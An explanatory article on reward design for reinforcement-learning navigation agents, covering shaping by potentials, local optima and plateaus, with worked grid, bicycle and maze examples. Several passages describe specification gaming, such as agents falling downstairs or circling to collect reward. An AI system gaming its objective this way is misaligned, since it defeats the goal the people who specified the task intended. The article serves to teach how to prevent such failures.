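# Reward-function design and local optima in reinforcement learning for navigation

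## What a reward function is and three ways a navigation agent fails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. In navigation, the agent may control a robot, a drone, a simulated car or a game character, and its task is to get it from one place to another. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens at each step into a number. A person usually writes this rule before learning starts, and the agent receives no other description of the task.

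The goal of a navigation task is easy to state, but an agent can still fail in three ways. It can learn to do something other than travel, settle into a poor habit when a much better one exists, or learn nothing at all. These failures look alike from the outside because the robot does not arrive, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can cause another.

### A grid as a Markov decision process

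Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. The map below has all of them. S is the start, G the goal, # a wall and H an open stairwell.

```
S H . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . G
```

Apart from the stairwell, the layout follows a grid that *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses to study navigation rewards. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The transitions determine which state follows each state and action. In this grid, a move shifts the agent by one cell, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. On a real floor a wheel might slip, so transitions are generally written as a probability P(s' | s, a) of landing in state s' after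 taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

An episode is one attempt, from S until the agent enters G, falls down H or runs out of time. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose entering G earns 1 and every other move earns 0, with γ = 0.99. The shortest route takes 12 moves and has a return of 0.99¹¹, about 0.90. A 30-move route has a return of about 0.75, so discounting alone makes the shorter route better. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

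The task metric measures what the designer cares about, which for a delivery robot might be the share of trips that end at the right door. The training reward is separate, and an agent can score well on one and poorly on the other. A sparse reward is given only when the agent completes the task, like the 1 for entering G. A dense reward provides information at most or all steps, for instance the distance by which each move brought the agent closer to the goal.

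In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests a simple way to check a reward by working out what the return adds up to. If an agent gets −1 for every move until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the travel time, so maximising the return minimises travel time. If it gets +1 for every move towards the goal and 0 otherwise, the return is the number of moves towards the goal, and the agent can get a higher return by never arriving.

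### How the agent improves its policy

Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move it nudges the estimate towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a small step size, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero and only entering G gives a reward. Every estimate stays at zero until the agent first enters G, which raises the estimate for the move it just made. The next time the agent moves into the cell it entered G from, the estimate for that earlier move rises too. Over repeated visits, value spreads backwards from G in this way, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

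Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of the policy, often the weights of a neural network. The policy gives a probability to each action. The agent records some runs (rollouts), estimates which small change in the parameters would raise the average return, and makes that change. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits the size of each change.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, write out the gradient for a row of cells in which the only choice is left or right. For each cell it is a product:

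(share of time spent in the cell) × (value of going right − value of going left)

If the agent never visits a cell, the first factor is zero, and the update doesn't change its policy there, even if the other direction would be much better. Q-learning has the same weakness because it corrects only its estimates for moves the agent has made.

### Why random movement seldom finds a distant goal

At first the agent moves more or less at random. On the map above, the shortest route to G takes 12 moves, and 60 of the 4¹² possible 12-move sequences reach it. The agent therefore has about a 1 in 280,000 chance of taking a shortest route.

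Random wandering is more likely to succeed than that figure suggests, because the agent can undo its mistakes. In an empty room of 7 by 7 cells, a random walker needs about 250 moves on average to get from one corner to the opposite one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar allow 324 steps per episode, so an agent in a small room will often reach the goal by chance.

The walker's chance of reaching the goal falls quickly with distance. After n random moves, it is typically only about √n cells from where it began, or 18 cells after 324 moves. If the goal lies 30 cells due east across an open floor, the walker has about a 2 per cent chance of getting even that far east within one episode. At 100 cells, the chance is below one in a hundred trillion.

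So designers add guidance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe a simple way to do this, giving the agent an extra bonus for every step towards the goal. They warn that the agent may circle in place to collect the bonus, and that a bonus based on straight-line distance may lead it up against a wall.

### Three failures on one map

Keep the map and the task metric (does the agent reach G?), and vary the reward.

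The first failure arises with Knox's reward of −1 for every move until the episode ends. This reward is sound in Knox's grid, where only the goal ends an episode, but here the stairwell ends it too. The best route to G has a return of −12 before discounting, while a single step to the right, down the stairs, has a return of −1, so falling is the optimal policy. This is a misspecified optimum, meaning behaviour that is the best possible under the written reward but fails the task. More training makes the agent fall more reliably, and a better optimiser finds the stairs sooner. The repair is to change the reward, for example by giving a reward of −100 for a fall.

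An agent that learns to throw itself downstairs is reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute the fault to how the task is specified, not to the learning algorithm.

A stronger algorithm can make matters worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error, while a weaker algorithm would have missed the exploit and stayed closer to what the designer meant.

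Now suppose the stairwell is covered and S is a charging dock. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step in the dock and 2 for each step in any other cell, with no further penalties once it reaches G. It can stay in the dock by pushing against the outer wall. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the total discounted penalty is 100 for staying forever and about 22 for the 12-move trip. The reward function is fine, since the trip has a much smaller penalty. But early in training the agent wanders without ever reaching G, receiving a penalty of 2 per step, so it learns to return to the dock and stay there. From then on, every small change to its policy increases the total penalty. If it occasionally steps out, the rest of its policy takes it straight back, so it receives extra penalties and gains nothing.

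That is a local optimum: a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy is better. Bhandari and Russo prove the point for a row of cells with these same costs, when every episode starts at the cheap end. They also give a smaller example with two rooms, where one can see the whole landscape. Staying in the left room costs 1 per step, staying in the right room costs nothing, and crossing either way costs 2. The policy is a single number θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either room. For γ = 0.9 and a start on the left, the expected total cost works out as

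10 + 19θ − 27θ²

The cost is 10 at θ = 0, rises to about 13.3 near θ = 0.35, and falls to 2 at θ = 1. With the same reward and algorithm, an agent that starts at θ = 0.2 slides back to 0 and never leaves the left room, while one that starts at θ = 0.5 ends up on the right.

More training of the same kind doesn't help an agent in this position, but a different kind of search or different starting points can. Bhandari and Russo show that a finite problem has no bad local optimum if the agent may use any policy and its episodes start in all the important states. The two-room agent doesn't meet the first condition, because it must use one number for both rooms, and the docked robot doesn't meet the second. Real robots often meet neither condition.

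Still, an agent that stops improving has not necessarily reached a local optimum. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO on a trading game with a known best strategy. They checked the reward against the theory and used supervised training to show that their networks could approximate the best actions. When the game included random client orders, PPO remained inaccurate after four million steps. In their tests, PPO's estimates of future reward did not reliably rank nearby actions, so there may well have been a better direction that the agent could not measure.

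The last failure occurs under the earlier sparse reward, 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise, when G is a hundred cells away. Every policy that never reaches G returns 0, and so do all the policies close to it. The agent is on a plateau, a region where the reward hardly changes and learning has no direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes learning under such a reward as a random walk through the policy's parameters.

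An agent that occasionally tries every action can still get almost no learning signal when the reward is far away. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) study a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where the agent picks the one useful action out of four with probability below a quarter. For long chains, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, that is less than 10⁻⁷¹, which is too small for any computer to distinguish from zero using a sample of rollouts.

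On a plateau, more training only gives the agent more chances to reach the goal by luck, which helps when the chain has 20 cells but is hopeless at 100. Algorithms designed to explore systematically can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length, as Agarwal and colleagues note, so the difficulty comes from methods that follow the gradient rather than from the task itself.

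A designer whose robot does not reach the goal can tell these cases apart with a fairly quick test. The designer steers the agent to the goal by hand and scores that run with the training reward. If the learned behaviour scores higher than the hand-steered run, the reward is wrong. If it scores lower, the problem is in the learning, and the designer can then compare the returns of the agent's own rollouts. Identical returns suggest a plateau, while returns that differ, with every small variation in behaviour scoring worse, suggest a local optimum.

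### What the textbooks advise and what designers do

The standard advice is to reward only the outcome. Knox finds this advice in two leading textbooks, by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto, and condenses it to "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning, not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Sutton and Barto add that designers should build what they know about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates rather than the reward.

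The advice to reward only the outcome guards well against a misspecified optimum, but it does little about plateaus and produces one when the goal is far away. I think this is why practice departs from the advice in most of the field. Knox reports that 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving used shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning towards the task. Eight of those 13 papers were examined closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the reward for the task itself.

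In a survey of 24 expert practitioners that Knox describes, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it did, editing the reward and training again. This makes it hard to tell why an agent failed, because the designer edits the reward whether the agent is stuck on a plateau or the reward is wrong. An edit that gets a stuck agent moving may also change which behaviour is optimal, and the designer may not notice until a stronger algorithm finds that behaviour. Knox and colleagues saw a related effect in experiments, where reward functions that worked best in one learning set-up could be suboptimal in another.

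## The bicycle that rode in circles, and shaping by potentials

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early example of a shaping reward gone wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, wanted an agent to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm closely related to Q-learning that also applies each correction to the moves made shortly before.

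Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing half of the problem. At each time step the agent receives five numbers: the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. It then picks one of nine combinations of a push on the handlebars and a shift of weight. Its reward is −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 otherwise, and it has to keep the bicycle up for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 kilometres.

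Riding to a goal is much harder, because an untrained agent falls off long before it reaches the goal by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### Why the circles paid

A bicycle riding in circles earns the bonus during the half of each lap when it approaches the goal and loses nothing during the half when it moves away. Suppose the bonus is one point per metre gained and the goal is 600 metres off. Riding straight there earns 600 points and ends the episode. A lap with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points, so the circling agent matches that total after ten laps, which take about eleven minutes at 2.8 metres per second, and exceeds it if it keeps circling.

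Riding in circles was an optimum of a misspecified reward function. The agent had learned to balance and hold a steady curve, which is hard, and Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured circling.

They also gave a physical reason, that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle. This may have mattered a good deal, because a straight ride earns the bonus about three times as fast as a circle. An agent that discounts later rewards steeply would therefore do better to ride straight, if it could do so without falling.

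The agent did eventually learn to reach the goal. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, reports that it took 1,700 practice rides to learn to ride and thousands more to learn to ride to a goal, and calls the resulting style "rather drunken". Cook had also tried to write a reward for a simulated bicycle, using a controller that could run the simulator forward to compare its options. When Cook rewarded staying upright, the bicycle nearly stopped and balanced by spinning its handlebars. When rewarded for speed, it swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly sped it up. When rewarded for going straight, it did so and fell over, because staying up would have required a swerve.

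Designers still have to guard against agents that collect reward without making progress. In *CycleRL* (2026), a bicycle controller earns a constant reward for every time step it stays upright. The designers gave more weight to the rewards for speed and heading so that it would not learn to stand still.

### A loop of four states

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the circling bicycle to a handful of states. A four-state version is enough to show the problem. The bicycle can move forward from s₁ through s₂ and s₃ to s₄. From s₄ it can either enter the goal, for a reward of 100, or turn back to s₁. All other steps give a reward of −1.

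Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between the four states. The last column of the table shows a different remedy, explained below.

| Step | Step cost only | With the bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| s₂ to s₃ | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| s₃ to s₄ | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| s₄ back to s₁ | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +5 | −4 |

With the bonus, going straight to the goal earns 106. But every lap adds 5, so without discounting or a time limit the agent can always do better by riding one more lap first. Whether discounting fixes this depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 126 and going straight to the goal about 103. With γ = 0.98, circling is worth about 64 and going straight to the goal about 100.

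The better remedy is to give each state a number, called its potential, and to reward the change in potential. Let the potentials of s₁ to s₄ be 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each forward step still earns 3 extra, but turning back from s₄ to s₁ now loses the 9 that the agent gained on the way. A lap therefore earns −4, the sum of its step penalties, so the agent once again has no reason to circle.

### The theorem and its proof

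Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy always works. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and for each step from s to s' add the shaping reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The new reward R + F then has exactly the same optimal policies as R, even if Φ is a bad guess about which states are good.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which any optimal value function satisfies. It expresses the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

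Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s', a') ]

Here E is the average over the states s' that may follow. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again, moving the subtracted part into the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]

The middle terms are F. If we write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s', a') ]

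This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal value function of that task. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If Φ(s) is 3 and going left, right and up were worth 5, 4 and 1 before shaping, they are now worth 2, 1 and −2, and left is still best.

Klassen notes that the same subtraction works for the values of any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 2 short of the best possible return under the shaped reward also falls 2 short under the original one. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

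### Adding up the shaping rewards

Another way to see why the theorem holds is to add up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

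γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run continues forever and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one point to another is the same whatever path is taken.

A loop can earn some shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, although people sometimes conclude that it can't. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.99. An agent that stands still there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 over an endless run. But every other endless run from that state also earns 10 in shaping rewards, so standing still gives no advantage.

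The γ in the formula is essential. If the designer of the four-state loop uses plain differences, Φ(s') − Φ(s), while the agent discounts with γ = 0.99, each lap gives the agent a net discounted shaping reward of about 0.18, because the loss of 9 comes after the three gains of 3 and is discounted more. That is too little to make circling worthwhile here, but it could be enough in a task with smaller step penalties.

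### Whether other shaping rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any added reward that is not based on a potential will change the optimal policies in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore be sure of preserving the optimal policies only by using potentials.

Other shaping rewards can be harmless in a particular environment. In the four-state loop, a bonus of 1 per forward step would do no damage, because a lap would earn 3 − 4 = −1. But the designer has to know the loop and its costs to be sure of this. If each step cost 0.5 instead of 1, a lap would earn +1 and the agent would circle again.

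The original converse assumes that, for all the designer knows, the agent might jump from any state to any other. Designers usually know more than that, but Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out such jumps often still leaves potentials as the only added reward that is safe in every case. This holds even if the designer knows that the world is a grid and is unsure only about where the walls are. Their proof requires that whenever two different states could come next, the agent might be able to choose between them.

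The converse doesn't make every other shaping reward useless, as Bahrpeyma stresses. A designer can sometimes prove that a different form is safe under particular conditions by using further facts about the task or restricting the extra reward in some other way.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in picking a useful one. The proof does suggest an ideal choice, Φ(s) = V*(s), where V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s. Every state then has an optimal value of zero in the shaped task. The best action in each state has an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

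In the four-state loop, the best possible returns (V*) starting from s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as potentials and no discounting, a forward step earns −1 + 1 = 0, while going back from s₄ to s₁ earns −1 − 3 = −4. A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so the practical advice is to use a rough estimate of it.

Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, with no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal thus gains about 0.8 cells per step, so the potential was

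Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8

The Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. A cell 8 steps from the goal has a potential of −10 because the agent will need about 10 moves to reach the goal. A move that brings the agent one cell closer raises the potential by 1.25 and has a reward of −1. With slips included, a move aimed at the goal earns about zero on average and a move aimed away from it earns about −2, much as they would with the ideal potential.

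The experiment compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀ and with ½Φ₀. The halved potential tests how exact the estimate has to be, because it still increases toward the goal but understates the remaining cost by half.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. Ng and colleagues instead counted the subgoals already achieved, n, out of five (the four flags and the goal):

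Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, and the 0.5 comes from assuming the agent is halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 50, the potential begins at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The potential doesn't change between flags, so it doesn't guide the agent to the next one. The state includes the number of flags collected, so the agent can't earn the same rise twice. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes from these experiments that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find useful shaping rewards.

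### Shaping as a set of starting values

Four years later, Wiewiora (2003) gave a short proof, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for Q-learning these rewards have the same effect as changing the initial estimates. The proof compares two learners. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with the estimate Φ(s) for every action in state s.

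Suppose both learners have the same experience, a step from s to s' with reward r. Q-learning corrects an estimate by a fraction of its error, and the first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ max [ Q(s', a') + Φ(s') ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

These are the same number, so both learners make the same correction and their estimates still differ by exactly Φ. The argument repeats at the next step. The learners also behave the same way, as long as they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. The usual rules do this, whether they always take the best action or occasionally take a random one.

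So a designer with a table of Q-values can skip the shaping rewards and write the potentials into the table before training, in line with Sutton and Barto's advice. The equivalence also helps explain why a bad potential doesn't change the optimal policy, since Q-learning can correct a bad starting estimate if it keeps trying every action.

A bad starting estimate can still slow learning a great deal. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. Actions it has tried then tend to look better than those it hasn't, so it repeats them. If the initial values are too high, untried actions look attractive, and in an environment without randomness the agent finds the goal in polynomial time. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava-grid experiments, potentials that shared an optimal policy likewise differed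 in how well agents learned.

The equivalence is exact when the value estimates are stored in a table. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The telescoping sum left a term γᵀΦ(s_T) for the last state. It vanishes in an endless run, but most navigation episodes end, and the agent's actions help determine where. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the optimal policy.

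In Grześ's example, the agent chooses between two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with potential 0, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. For any γ above about 0.1, shaping makes the first exit the better choice, even though its original reward is 0.

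The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The shaped rewards for the two exits are then the correct 0 and 100. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally subtracts a state's potential when the agent takes its next step, but there is no next step after the last state.

Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move instead. This doesn't work, because a designer could put the potentials of 1,000 and 10 on the states just before the exits, and the difference would remain in the agent's total reward.

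The rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit. The state the agent is in when time runs out counts as terminal for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Breaking the rule at the time limit may matter little if the episode is long and there is discounting. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's set-up, with 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most 4 per cent of the largest potential. Breaking the rule is harmless when there is no discounting, every episode ends at a goal and all goals share the same potential, because this adds the same amount to every return.

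*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of following the rule. Suppose only the goal gives a reward. With zero potential at the end, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent stopped one cell short or never left the start, so the plateau remains in the returns. Potentials help Q-learning because it learns from the reward at each step. They don't guide a method that evaluates an action only by the full return that followed, because the potentials cancel in that sum. The 2023 method therefore lets terminal states keep their potentials, which gives up the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy for a stronger effect on learning speed.

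## The maze with the goal behind a wall

The bicycle circled because its reward function favoured circling. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studies mazes where the reward function favours the right behaviour but the agent still doesn't learn it.

The point maze is a 10-by-10 grid of cells, with exactly one path between any two cells. The agent is a point that starts near the bottom left corner and has 50 steps to reach a goal near the top right. At each step it receives its own coordinates and the goal's, but no information about the walls. It then chooses how far to move in each direction, up to 0.95 cells. It succeeds if it gets within 0.15 cells of the goal.

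The agent receives a single reward, at the end of the episode:

1 if it reached the goal, and −d(s_T, g) if it did not

Here s_T is the agent's final position, g is the goal, and d is the straight-line distance between them. The designer needs no extra knowledge to write this reward function, because the task already uses d to decide whether the agent has arrived. If the designer tests the reward function by steering the agent to the goal by hand, that run earns 1, while every failed run earns less than 0, so reaching the goal is the global optimum.

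PPO never reached the goal in five training runs. It consistently learned to go into a corridor at the top of the maze, which brings the agent close to the goal but doesn't lead there. To do better, the agent would first have to move away from the goal, which lowers its reward if it then runs out of time. A small bonus for keeping its actions random was not enough to get it out of the corridor.

Whether an agent ends up in such a trap depends on its initial policy. The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of policies from which training leads to that optimum. In the point maze, PPO's untrained policy was in the basin of the optimum in the top corridor.

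### Progress rewards and time limits

Designers often instead reward the reduction in distance since the previous step, d(t−1) − d(t). These rewards telescope, as they do with potentials, so over an episode of T steps the agent receives a total of d(0) − d(T), the start distance minus the end distance. An agent that walks into a corridor and back out loses on the way out only what it gained on the way in, which can make this reward look safer than it is.

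All rollouts from one place start at the same distance from the goal, so ranking them by total progress is the same as ranking them by how close to the goal they end. With an extra reward of 1 for arriving, the total differs from the reward of Trott and colleagues only by the constant start distance, d(0). If a time limit ends the episode, the agent faces the same trap.

The progress reward is a shaping reward with potential −d and no discounting. Setting the potential to zero when time runs out, as Grześ's rule requires, would remove the trap from the return but leave a plateau.

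*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) uses exactly this progress reward in a test maze. According to the paper, the agent must first move away from the goal, which creates a local optimum that is hard to escape. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) uses the same formula with shortest-path distance, so each step of a necessary detour counts as progress.

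### Three decisions in a dead end

A small example shows how the trap arises. An agent stands in a dead end, 2 metres in a straight line from the goal, with a wall between them. The route to the goal has three legs, and before each leg the agent chooses "leave" with probability θ. Otherwise, it stays where it is until time runs out. It is 3 metres from the goal after one leg and 4 metres after two. The table gives the reward for each outcome under three reward functions.

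| Where the agent ends | Probability | Minus straight-line distance | Sparse reward | Minus legs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dead end | 1 − θ | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| After one leg | θ(1 − θ) | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| After two legs | θ²(1 − θ) | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| At the goal | θ³ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding up gives the expected return J. For the straight-line distance it is

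J = −2 − θ − θ² + 5θ³

The slope of this curve is −1 − 2θ + 15θ², which is negative below θ = 1/3 and positive above it. J is −2 at θ = 0, falls to about −2.26 at θ = 1/3, and then rises to 1 at θ = 1. The dead end's basin of attraction is therefore every θ below 1/3. A policy-gradient method that starts at θ = 0.3 moves down to 0 and stays in the dead end, while one that starts at 0.4 moves up to 1 and reaches the goal every time.

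The goal appears in J only through θ³. When θ is small, that term is tiny compared with −θ, the penalty for walking one leg and stopping. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, call the policy gradient myopic for this reason. If an agent never leaves and we raise its probability of leaving to a small ε, a run with one departure has a probability of about ε, but a run with three has a probability of only ε³. The slope at zero therefore depends only on runs with a single departure, all of which are penalized.

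With the sparse reward, J = θ³. The slope is never negative, so there is no trap, but at θ = 0.1 the slope is only 0.03. The agent is on a plateau there because it reaches the goal about once in a thousand episodes and every other episode returns 0.

If the reward counts the remaining legs instead, the expected return is

J = −3 + θ + θ² + 2θ³

This rises from −3 to 1, with a slope of at least 1 everywhere. At θ = 0.1 the slope is 1.26, or 42 times that of the sparse reward. Counting legs measures distance along a path the agent can take. θ = 1 is best under all three reward functions, which differ only in whether a learner can get there from a small θ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite the mazes of Trott and colleagues, then remark that faster learning may not be the main benefit of shaping in such tasks.

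### When each decision has its own probability

The single θ might seem to be what causes the trap, since the agent can't learn to leave in one place without also changing what it does in the others. So let it leave the dead end with probability θ₁, continue after one leg with probability θ₂, and continue after two legs with probability θ₃. For the straight-line distance, the expected return becomes

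J = −2 − θ₁ − θ₁θ₂ + 5θ₁θ₂θ₃

and its slope with respect to θ₁ is

−1 − θ₂ + 5θ₂θ₃

The slope is positive only if the agent is already quite likely to finish the route once it has left. It is 0.2 when θ₂ and θ₃ are both 0.6, but −0.25 when both are 0.5.

The agent might still get out if it learns the later legs in time. The slopes for θ₂ and θ₃ are θ₁(5θ₃ − 1) and 5θ₁θ₂. Both contain the factor θ₁ because the agent can practise the later legs only when it leaves. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, θ₂ and θ₃ rise fast enough to turn the slope for θ₁ positive, and the agent learns to reach the goal. If they all start at 0.1, the slope for θ₁ is −1.05, while those for θ₂ and θ₃ are −0.05 and 0.05. The probability of leaving then drops to zero before the other two have changed much. After that, the slopes for θ₂ and θ₃ are zero because the agent never reaches the later legs.

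### What the convergence proofs assume

These traps are consistent with the proofs that policy-gradient methods find the best policy, because those proofs hold under specific conditions. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a policy with a separate score for every action in every state, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. They assume exact gradients, small enough steps, and some chance of starting an episode in any state.

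In the dead-end example, suppose a third of the episodes start in the dead end, a third after one leg and a third after two. An episode that starts after two legs has an expected return of −4 + 5θ₃. The slope with respect to θ₃ is 5, so θ₃ rises even if the agent never leaves the dead end. Once θ₃ is above 0.2, episodes that start after one leg push θ₂ up too. When both are near 1, the slope for θ₁ is near 3 and the agent learns to leave the dead end, having learned the route backwards from the goal.

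An agent that always starts in the dead end gets no such help. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a version of the method that adjusts the probabilities directly. For each state, they divide the share of time the best policy spends there by the share of episodes that start there, and they show that the number of updates needed is at most proportional to the square of the largest such ratio. If the best route passes through a state where no episode starts, that ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Bhandari and Russo, whose guarantee also depends on the start states, note that many applied researchers restart their agents in a wide range of states. This is easy in a simulator but can be laborious with a real robot.

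Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the softmax version needs full coverage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that in general it does, using a counterexample in which every state leads only back to itself. If no episode starts in a given state, the agent never learns what to do there. This failure is mild, because an agent that starts elsewhere never enters that state. The paper leaves the question open for a class of more connected problems.

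Softmax probabilities never reach exactly zero, so an agent with exact gradients can eventually leave the dead end. But if all three probabilities start at 0.1, θ₁ falls below one in a trillion before its gradient turns positive. An agent that estimates gradients from its own rollouts would in practice never see itself leave.

Full coverage doesn't guarantee fast learning either. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves the result in its title even when start states are spread evenly over the whole space. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* shows how much the starting policy matters, using an example with one state and three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent for these actions is close to the best policy after 100 updates. One that starts with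 1, 5 and 94 per cent first shifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

### Sibling Rivalry

Trott and colleagues keep the fixed start and the straight-line distance, and add a reward for ending far from the place where the agent tends to get stuck. They call that place the anti-goal, ḡ. A rollout that reaches the goal still earns 1, and any other rollout earns

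min [ 0, −d(s_T, g) + d(s_T, ḡ) ]

The cap at 0 ensures that no failed rollout earns as much as a successful one.

In this version of the earlier example, the anti-goal is in the dead end and the way out leads off to one side. After one leg the agent is 3 metres from the goal and 2.5 metres from the dead end, so ending there earns −0.5. After two legs it is 4 metres from the goal and 3.5 metres from the dead end, so ending there also earns −0.5. Staying in the dead end still earns −2. With a single θ, the expected return is −2 + 1.5θ + 1.5θ³, which rises as θ increases from 0.

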